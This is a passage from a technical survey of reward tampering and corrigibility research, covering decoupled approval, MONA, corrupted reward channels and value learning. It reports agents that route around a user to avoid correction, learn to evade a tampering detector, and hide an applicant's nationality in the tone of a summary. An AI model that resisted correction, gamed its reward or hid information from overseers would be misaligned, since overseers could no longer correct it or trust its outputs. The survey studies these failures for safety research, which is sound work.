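The agent can still have a motive to avoid correction. The direct route to the rocks passes through the user's square, where the user corrects the code. An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function foresees that after the correction it would collect diamonds, which its present function scores at −1. So it goes around the user, keeps the faulty function and collects rocks.

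A second version ignores such changes and plans as if it would always use its current reward function. It expects to collect rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the direct route. When the user corrects the code, the agent uses the corrected function for its next plan and collects diamonds.

The second agent gets the right result because it wrongly predicts its own behaviour. It neither resists nor seeks correction, so if the user had stood in a distant corner, the agent would have collected rocks. Unlike the first agent, it also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave the choice between the two to the designers. The training method may affect which one they get. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the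 actions the agent actually takes, tend to produce agents that anticipate them.

Both versions require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not later versions of itself. For the agent that anticipates changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

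### Learning the intended function

Unlike either version, a direct learner plans to learn what the user wants, because it treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game is an example. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds.

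This eagerness depends on the prior over values and on the model of human choice. The agent never observes the intended function, so it can't learn from experience how reliably people's corrections reflect it. The designers have to specify this, and the common assumption that people choose more or less rationally doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted. With a poor model, the agent might dismiss a correction it should accept. The agent also has a motive to get more information, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

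The table compares these designs with one that uses the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a safe default policy.

| Design | Behaviour in the rocks-and-diamonds world | Attitude to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | Avoids or reverses it when that pays |
| Current function, anticipating changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists it |
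| Current function, ignoring changes | Passes the user and collects diamonds | Neither resists nor seeks it |
| Direct learner | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Seeks it, but may dismiss it as uninformative |
| Counterfactual function | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds | May ignore one that would not have happened under the default |

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these designs. The agent would learn about values and plan for what it might learn, but ignore possible changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to prevent this.

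### Tampering with the inputs

An agent with a perfectly secure reward function can still tamper with the function's input, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Hibbard proposes computing reward from the agent's model of the world, which removes the motive for this.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's model represents 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would now encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to stop its model from changing, even if the change would make its predictions more accurate, while an agent that ignores future changes has no such reason.

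Under the stated assumptions, neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for an agent that scores plans by applying its current reward function to its beliefs and ignores future changes to both. The designers still have to write a reward function that describes what they want.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

These analyses describe ideal planners. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same aim to the algorithms that train neural networks. Its agent learns from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Because approval already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

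In ordinary training, the supervisor evaluates the action the agent has just taken, and that action may have corrupted the evaluation. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, asks the supervisor to evaluate the second, and learns only from that evaluation. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore affects the scores of all possible queries equally.

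Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the feedback. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action, so working scores 6 and pressing scores 5. If the agent presses 90 percent of the time, the scores are 10 and 9. Working always scores 1 more than pressing, which is the true difference between the supervisor's ratings.

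The general proof covers policy gradients, a method that adjusts a network's parameters to make well-rated actions more likely. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in state s, and c the corruption. The direction that makes k more likely is ∇ log π(k | s). Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the average update splits into two parts:

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

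The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in some is offset by decreases in others. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update, although it can still distort individual updates.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the answer to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves. If the button added 10 only to answers about pressing, a query about pressing would score 10 times the probability that the agent presses. Pressing would score higher than working once this probability exceeded 1/10. The method might still work if such actions were rare enough at the start, but Uesato and colleagues do not prove this.

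The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that DeepMind introduced in 2020. REALab stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent earns 1 for each small apple and 10 for a large apple behind a door. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10.

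| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, which it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

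Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval. Decoupling then reduced the remaining tampering by more than half. The agent in the last row had no motive to touch the blocks, so about 6 percent of episodes probably involve accidental collisions with them.

The tampering detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and evaded detection in 46 percent of episodes.

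The method worked even though REALab's blocks don't satisfy the assumption behind its proof. But the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could evaluate. Uesato and colleagues averaged each result over only two training runs.

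### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

REALab's approval agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go out of their way to create an opportunity. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this effect, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that are each insufficient alone, such as tampering with a sensor and then exploiting it.

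An ordinary learner chooses an action for its immediate reward and all the rewards that might follow. A MONA agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer recognises each step as useful. It gets no credit for a step that prepares for later tampering unless the overseer also approves of that step. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for instance by misleading the overseer about it.

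One test of MONA uses a small grid called Camera Dropbox, where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and it can score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera. If the honest route took 10 steps and the dishonest one took 25, their total rewards would be 0.90 and 1.75, so an ordinary learner would block the camera. A MONA agent gets no immediate reward for blocking the camera, and doing so departs from the honest plan on which the overseer bases approval.

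Two further experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that the program could pass them without solving the problem. With the same rewards, ordinary training earned more recorded reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because Farquhar and colleagues first instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

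In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. MONA's score didn't change, and it was about as high as possible without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still produced the hidden code, so the penalty wasn't what caused it.

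### The limits of approval

The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. In the safest version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. At the other extreme is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which they wait for the final result and reward the agent based on it.

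Safer approval restricts what the agent can learn. With perfect approval, a MONA agent would find the best possible policy, and with approval based on how well an expert would be expected to do from each point, it would do at least as well as the expert. But it would be unlikely to learn a good strategy that its overseer failed to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. Because of this limitation, they advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead.

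MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that listed the expected answers. Designers therefore have to divide a task into steps small enough to evaluate. The agent's short horizon also doesn't guarantee safety, since the agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looked good for another reason.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. With exact approval, a neural network trained with MONA never blocked the camera to score twice and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of cases, while ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent. These figures come from data released with the original work, so they are not an independent replication. Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers that estimated whether an action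 belonged to honest or dishonest behaviour. With the best of these, the agent also never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

That result is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might restore its ability or bring back the cheating.

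### Assuming that people share values

An agent may also gain by manipulating the person who teaches another agent. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people who each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. Each person states which of two vaccine types they prefer, and both assistants hear both statements. The first person's assistant can poison the second person, who then gives no feedback. This changes what the second person's assistant learns and therefore what it makes.

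Ward proposes a shared value prior, the assumption that all people have similar reward functions. The first assistant can then learn about its own user from what the second person says, which gives it a reason not to silence her. Suppose the first assistant is 60 percent sure which vaccine its user prefers, making the right one is worth 1, and silencing the second person is worth 0.3. If the assistant assumes that the two people's values are unrelated, listening to her is worth nothing, so it silences her. If it assumes that their values are identical, listening raises its chance of being right from 0.6 to 1. That is worth 0.4, more than the 0.3 from silencing her, so it listens.

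But once the assistant is 90 percent sure of its user's preference, listening is worth only 0.1, and the incentive to silence her returns. Rohin Shah therefore objected that the assumption is a temporary solution at best, and added that it may be false. Ward, who had listed both problems himself, replied that he wasn't sure he endorsed this particular prior but thought this kind of assumption was the right sort of solution. The prior could also encourage an assistant to interrogate or threaten people, since their reactions would reveal their preferences.

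Ward also proves a limit on learning values from people who may have been manipulated. If a manipulator can make someone behave in any way, and chooses that behaviour without regard to what the person values, then an observer can't learn anything about the person's values from what they do. He adds that the same problem arises if the observer merely doesn't know whether manipulation has occurred. That seems too strong, because an observer who thinks manipulation is unlikely can still learn something from the person's behaviour.

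### How the assumptions compare with those of a prior and a ban

Unlike the approval methods, Everitt and Hutter's scheme needs a set of candidate utility functions that includes the true one, and a prior that matches the agent's predictions wherever the sensor works. But its consistency test bans any corruption that changes the rewards the agent predicts, while the proof for decoupled approval covers only corruption that shifts all answers equally. If an agent permanently jams its sensor at one value, every query returns the same answer and the agent learns nothing more from decoupled approval. The consistency test would rule out jamming the sensor in any state where the prior allows more than one reward.

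A direct learner starts from the same kind of prior but also needs a model of corrupted evidence, which the ban makes unnecessary. An agent that scores plans by its current reward function needs neither, but it relies on people to notice and correct a bad reward function.

The ban also blocks tampering that the agent foresees as a side effect of another plan. An agent that only lacks a motive to tamper may still knock over a sensor while pursuing another goal. But, as Hibbard noted of constraints in general, the agent has a reason to disable the test that enforces the ban, unless the test also covers disabling it.

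The schemes also require different kinds of human judgement. Everitt and Hutter's judge scores a state after the agent has reached it, which takes little skill if the state is a finished chess game. An overseer who gives approval has to judge each move in advance, and the agent can learn only the strategies whose moves the overseer recognises as good.

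## Can the agent tell a corrupted signal from an honest one?

The consistency test bans an action if the rewards the agent predicts after taking it don't match the agent's prior over values. The ban is useful only if this mismatch reliably separates corrupted rewards from honest ones. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that no agent can separate them from observed rewards alone without assuming something about what corruption can look like.

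A corrupt-reward decision process models this problem with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The corruption function works like Everitt and Hutter's delusion function, but it also covers unplanned errors. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew which world it was in.

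### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking a cake. If the sensor works, these are the true rewards. But the same observations fit a world in which each true reward is 1 minus the observed one, so the shower is worth 0 and the cake 0.8. Observing more rewards would not help the robot learn which world it is in.

| Robot's choice | True reward if the sensor works | True reward in the mirror world | Largest regret |
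|---|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always bake | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half of each | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two true rewards in each row add up to 1, so the robot loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem extends this to all such processes. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy.

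Treating reward as evidence, as a value learner does, isn't enough to tell a corrupted signal from an honest one. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that tries to maximise true reward in an easy setting, where at most two states are corrupt, good states are common and the agent can stay in any state. Suppose it visits ten states, observes rewards from 0.1 to 1, and settles in the state it judges best. The same observations fit a world in which that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. In that world the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step, even though it reasoned correctly from its prior.

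### Checking one report against another

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never finds evidence against an inflated reward. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the agent can observe both rewards from either state, and sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second from both, those must be the true rewards, because at least one of the states is not corrupt.

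If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking the majority value. With two corrupt states, observations from five states are enough, because at least three must be right. A single observation from a state known to be safe also works. Everitt and colleagues think stories about human life and careful human evaluations could meet these conditions, because both can describe situations far from where the agent is.

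Everitt and colleagues are less optimistic about Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game, in which the human's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. They describe a case where the robot always misperceives the human's action in one state. The robot can't tell whether the human likes that state or its own perception is faulty. If it considers a fault less likely, it stays in that state forever. The robot can't change what the human values, but it never learns what that is.

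The majority vote also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, but a person with poor judgement might give the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function is fixed, and leave open what happens if the agent can change it. An agent that could tamper with one source after another might corrupt more than q of them.

Designers can instead assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corruption produces sudden jumps. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) do this in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. In one of their grids, neighbouring squares should differ by at most 1, but a corrupt corner shows a reward of 11 next to squares worth 7 and 6. Their algorithm marks the states with the worst violations as corrupt until no violations remain. An agent using it earned a true reward of 64,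 the best possible, while an ordinary learner earned 48. It needed about twice as much experience as an agent that saw the true rewards. The designers must supply the measure of similarity, and an agent could avoid creating a jump by inflating its rewards gradually across neighbouring states.

Richer data also helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with language models. In a game with two options, the reported payouts may reverse after the fourth round, either because the payouts have swapped or because the reporter has started to lie. Each model also saw one verified result, which is enough to tell which has happened because a reporter who starts lying in this game lies in every later round. The three larger models identified a lying reporter at least 93 percent of the time on average. But one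 of them, Qwen2.5-72B, called an honest reporter a liar 38 percent of the time even when nothing had changed.

The models had to answer with a single letter, so they might do better if allowed to reason first. Newer models might also do better. Still, an agent that made this kind of mistake would reject honest evidence as well as corrupted evidence.

### Choosing at random among good options

The paper's other remedy, quantilisation, uses only ordinary rewards. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward reaches some threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest. Suppose at most one of 100 states is corrupt, and at least ten have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. With a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of the states the agent might choose are uncorrupted, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that always chose the state with the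 highest observed reward might choose the corrupt one and get a true reward of 0.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. Goal tiles are worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
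|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Random choice helped most when there were several good tiles. The threshold of 0.8 comes from the paper's formula for a grid of this size, but it did badly with one goal tile because the formula assumes that high rewards are common. Results also varied widely between runs. An agent with many ways to tamper and few ways to do its task well would usually tamper if it chose randomly among high rewards.

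### A reversed sensor that passes the test

Everitt and Hutter's scheme avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that the designers know a few states in which the sensor works, and that the agent's predictions B match its beliefs C about values in all such states. Even then, the test can fail if the prior assigns equal probability to a utility function and its mirror image.

Everitt and Hutter don't work through this case, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose u₁ scores a state X at 1 and u₂ scores it at −1, each with a prior of 1/2. C then gives each reward a probability of 1/2. If the agent reverses its sensor, the judge's 1 becomes −1 and vice versa, so B also gives each reward a probability of 1/2, and the reversed sensor passes the test.

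The agent then learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose that after one reward in X it can either stay there or move to a neutral state, which both functions score at 0:

| Right function | Sensor | Reward observed in X | Agent's conclusion | Next choice | True value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | working | 1 | u₁ | stay in X | 1 |
| u₂ | working | −1 | u₂ | move to neutral | 0 |
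| u₁ | reversed | −1 | u₂ | move to neutral | 0 |
| u₂ | reversed | 1 | u₁ | stay in X | −1 |

The next choice is worth 0.5 on average with a working sensor and −0.5 with a reversed one. But the agent evaluates the choice using its own future beliefs, so it expects 0.5 in both cases and has no reason to prefer the working sensor. Its average belief stays at 1/2, as it did when Armstrong and colleagues' chess agent swapped its reward functions before a coin flip.

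The test then makes the error harder to correct. Suppose u₂ is right and the agent has observed a 1 through the reversed sensor. B accounts for the sensor's condition, so it predicts that a working sensor would report −1 in X. But C is calculated as if the observed 1 were honest, so it gives 1. The test therefore bans X with a working sensor and allows X with a reversed one.

An unequal prior prevents this. If u₁ has a prior of 2/3, C assigns a probability of 2/3 to a reward of 1, while B assigns it 1/3 after a reversal. These differ, so the test bans the reversal, just as it would after a loss in Everitt and Hutter's chess example.

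Everitt and Hutter report that reversed sensors usually failed the test in their 20-state simulation because the prior was asymmetric. Some of that asymmetry was arbitrary. The candidates included the lines 0.5x and −0.5x, which are equally simple, but the prior depended on a function's position in a list and gave one line a third more weight than the other. A prior based only on simplicity would weight them equally. Designers could break such a tie by letting the agent collect some rewards in states with trusted sensors before it can alter anything. A single uncorrupted reward in X would settle whether u₁ or u₂ is right, and a reversed sensor would then fail the test.

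### When the two predictions only roughly match

In practice B and C will rarely match exactly, so designers would have to allow some difference between them. In the example above, if u₁ has a prior of p, a reversal changes the probability of each reward by |2p − 1|. The reversal passes when p is between 0.495 and 0.505 if the allowed difference is 0.01, and between 0.45 and 0.55 if it is 0.1.

A mismatch between B and C also gives the agent room to bias its evidence. Suppose that in some state, B assigns a probability of 0.48 to a reward of 1 when the sensor works, while C assigns 0.50 because the designers' prior fits imperfectly. A test that required an exact match would ban the working sensor. Allowing a difference of 0.02 lets it pass, but also admits a sensor rigged to report 1 with probability 0.52. If the only other reward is −1, rigging the sensor raises the expected reward by 0.04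 × 2 = 0.08. That may be too little to justify the effort once, but an agent that could do this in 100 similar decisions might gain 8.

The test also covers unlikely states. A realistic agent would assign some small probability to its sensor breaking no matter what the agent does, so no action would pass. The designers could make the test ignore states with a probability below, say, 1 in 1,000, but the agent could then take actions whose risk of corruption was just under that limit.

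### Utility functions that approve of tampering

One possible candidate, the utility function that scores each state by what the sensor reports, approves of tampering. Everitt and Hutter define it by taking an ordinary utility function u′ and passing its score through the sensor:

u_RL(s) = d_s(u′(s))

u_RL and u′ give the same score to any state in which the sensor works. This undermines Everitt and Hutter's method of inferring the prior from states with trusted sensors, because those states can't be used to determine how much weight each function should get. If the two functions together have a probability of 0.5, the equations fit equally well whether u_RL gets 0.01 or 0.49. A common least-squares routine, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, would give each 0.25.

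Even if u_RL has a low prior, one accident could make the agent certain of it. Suppose u′ has a prior of 0.99 and u_RL has a prior of 0.01. The chess program loses a game, which u′ scores at −1, just as an electrical fault jams the sensor at 1. The program treats this 1 as an honest reward, rules out u′ and becomes certain of u_RL. From then on, a sensor jammed at 1 passes the test, because under both B and C the reward is certain to be 1. The program also gives this state the highest possible value, so it now has a reason to jam the sensor.

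Everitt and Hutter suggested admitting only utility functions that ignore the sensor's condition, which would exclude u_RL from the start. They thought the set of all computable utility functions might carry no substantial risk even without this restriction. The accident suggests otherwise for an agent that keeps learning. But the restriction requires designers to separate the sensor from the rest of the agent's representation of the world, and the consistency test was meant to make that unnecessary.

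### Rare corruption over many steps

Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent with no incentive to tamper will rarely do so. This is a reasonable defence for a single action but a weaker one over many. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false reward, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. One may be enough to do lasting damage, because their agent gives a probability of 0 to any utility function that contradicts a reward, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability again.

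The agent could recover from a false reward if it allowed for errors in the signal. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions that always disagree, the right one has a probability of 0.99, and the agent assumes that 1 percent of rewards are false. A false reward lowers the right function's probability to 0.5, and an honest one then restores it to 0.99. But two false rewards in a row lower it to 0.01, and a jammed sensor can produce a long run of them.

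Random errors are easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes a method by Wang and colleagues that corrects rewards using an estimate of how often each kind of error occurs. For example, if an automatic checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and accepts 55 percent overall, then half of the answers are correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calculates that if an error has probability p of reversing all the test scores in a group of answers, the average training update is multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3 the average update still points the right way but is 40 percent of its normal size, and above p = 0.5 it points the wrong way.

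Other methods make no assumption about what the false rewards look like. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace some of the rewards with arbitrary values. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary falsify what the agent sees of its next state, a case that Everitt and colleagues had left open. In both, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected observations.

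An agent's choice of where to go affects how often it receives false rewards. If 1 state in 100 has a reversed sensor, an agent that visits all states equally gets a reversed reward 1 percent of the time, while an agent that stays in that state gets one every time.

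## Can human values be treated as a fixed fact?

An agent with a perfect record of what people do can still be wrong about what they want, because it needs a model of human choice to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong's main objection to designs that treat values as a fixed fact is that observation can't correct this model if it is wrong. People's values also change, partly because of what the agent does, so there may be no single set of values for it to discover.

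### The heroin model

In the online post *Heroin model*, Armstrong describes an agent that regards a person's preferences as an unchangeable historical fact but changes them anyway. The agent can either force heroin on the person or leave them alone. The person then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, is indifferent to it, avoids it or strongly avoids it. This response has almost no value in itself, but the agent treats it as evidence of what the person wants. A person given heroin will strongly seek more, while a person left alone will moderately avoid it.

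The agent considers five simple utility functions, from strong liking to strong dislike. It also considers compound functions, which combine one attitude that applies if the agent forces heroin on the person with another that applies if it doesn't. There are 25 such combinations, five of which are just the simple functions again. The agent's model of human choice is that people are rational, so their response always matches their attitude. Three of the functions are enough to show what happens:

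| What the person wants | Predicted response if given heroin | Predicted response if left alone | Value of forcing | Value of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes heroin | strongly avoids | strongly avoids | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly dislikes heroin | avoids | avoids | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly likes it if given it, mildly dislikes it if not | strongly seeks | avoids | 2 | 1 |

The agent starts with a sensible prior that gives probability 0.45 to each of the first two functions and spreads the remaining 0.1 over all the others. Forcing heroin on the person is then worth at most 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. The agent leaves them alone because that is worth at least 1.15.

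Now suppose the agent learns exactly how people react before it acts. Only the compound function in the last row predicts both reactions, so its probability rises to 1. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and leaving the person alone is worth 1. The agent therefore forces the drug, behaving worse than it did when its predictions were less accurate.

The error is in the model of human choice. A better model would include the fact that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever they value, so the agent would learn nothing about values from this reaction. It would still learn from people avoiding heroin when left alone. The remaining candidates would be mild dislike, with a prior of 0.45, and the compound functions that include mild dislike when left alone, with a combined prior of at most 0.1. Forcing heroin would then be worth at most (0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2)/0.55, or about −0.45, compared with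 1 for leaving the person alone.

The agent can't discover this better model by watching people. For each of the 25 possible pairs of reactions, one of the 25 functions makes the person's behaviour rational, so no reaction could be evidence against the assumption that people are rational. The agent also satisfies Armstrong and colleagues' definition of an uninfluenceable process, because the compound function is the right one in any environment where people react this way, regardless of what the agent does.

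### Does behaviour tell the agent to force the drug?

A commenter on *Heroin model* replied that the person's behaviour doesn't favour forcing the drug either. Subtracting 1,000 from the compound function's score whenever the agent forces heroin makes forcing worth −998, while leaving the person alone is still worth 1. The person would behave identically under both functions, because they never choose whether the agent drugs them, and once drugged they still prefer seeking more to avoiding it. The agent's decision therefore depends on which function its prior favours, which the model doesn't specify.

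The commenter also described evidence that could settle the matter. Suppose some event always accompanies the drug, and the person can help cause or prevent it. A rational person would try to cause it under the original function and prevent it under the version with 1,000 subtracted. If they did neither, the agent could infer that both outcomes were about equally good for them, and would have no reason to bring about one over the other.

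Armstrong agreed that an agent must put utility functions on a common scale before comparing them, and asked whether the same procedure could cover the two halves of a compound function. His model originally used reward signals, and the agent judged the size of a reward from what the person did next, so a desperate search for heroin would indicate a large reward. The commenter asked why it wouldn't instead indicate that going without heroin had become very unpleasant.

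They also disagreed about whether the agent makes preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter pointed out that addicts might want twice as much heroin as the agent could supply. Armstrong regarded heroin as only the first step. The agent could next offer a dose to anyone who said their true reward function was r. If it assumed that people answer rationally and that one dose matters little, it could confirm any r it chose. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would also fail, because behaviour would still not distinguish r from r − 1,000.

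The objection shows that better prediction alone is not enough to make such an agent force the drug. The scores of 2 and 1 came from Armstrong's list of candidate functions, not from the person's behaviour, and that list uses the same scale whether or not the agent forces heroin. But the objection doesn't make the agent safe. If behaviour fits more than one function, the agent's choice depends on its prior, and a prior that favours simple functions would give less weight to a version that subtracts an extra 1,000. What people try to cause or prevent is useful evidence, but the agent would again have to assume that their efforts are rational. Under that assumption, it should supply an addict's next dose, because the addict works hard to get it.

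Other commenters doubted that the person in the example was irrational. One imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. People who have started taking it have a good reason to continue, even though they had no reason to start. Another argued that heroin in effect replaces the person with someone who has different values. Armstrong answered that "heroin replaces the person's values" and "the person always had mixed values about heroin" predict the same behaviour, so the agent needs prior assumptions about what counts as irrational. A further comment pointed out that if the agent gives someone a sock and they then look for another, the formal structure is the same as in the heroin example, but the outcome could be acceptable.

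### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this doesn't solve the problem for values.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that the problem can't be due to a lack of data.

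Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Suppose a beginner at chess keeps losing the queen because they look only one move ahead. Here are five explanations that fit every move equally well:

| Pair | What the beginner wants | How the beginner chooses | What an agent that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | to win | looks one move ahead | help them win |
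| (p_π, 0) | nothing | makes these moves whatever they want | have no reason to help |
| (p_g, R_π) | to make exactly these moves | always picks the best-scoring move | keep them losing the queen |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | to avoid exactly these moves | always picks the worst-scoring move | stop them making these moves |
| (−p, −R) | to lose | acts as someone who wanted the opposite would | help them lose |

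The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The planner p_g always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Given any reward function, the planner −p does what p would do given the negative of that function, so the two minus signs in the last row cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate because each fits the behaviour without including anything a person would recognise as a motive.

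They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Their argument has two steps:

- Any pair that fits the behaviour also produces the policy, by applying p to R. The policy therefore needs hardly any more program than the simplest fitting pair.
- Each degenerate pair needs only a few extra instructions once the policy is available. For example, R_π just checks whether an action matches the policy.

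If the simplest fitting pair takes 1,000,000 bits and these conversions add at most 100, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). Small differences in length can still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. A gap of ten bits would make the shorter pair about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one, but nothing guarantees that the shorter pair is right.

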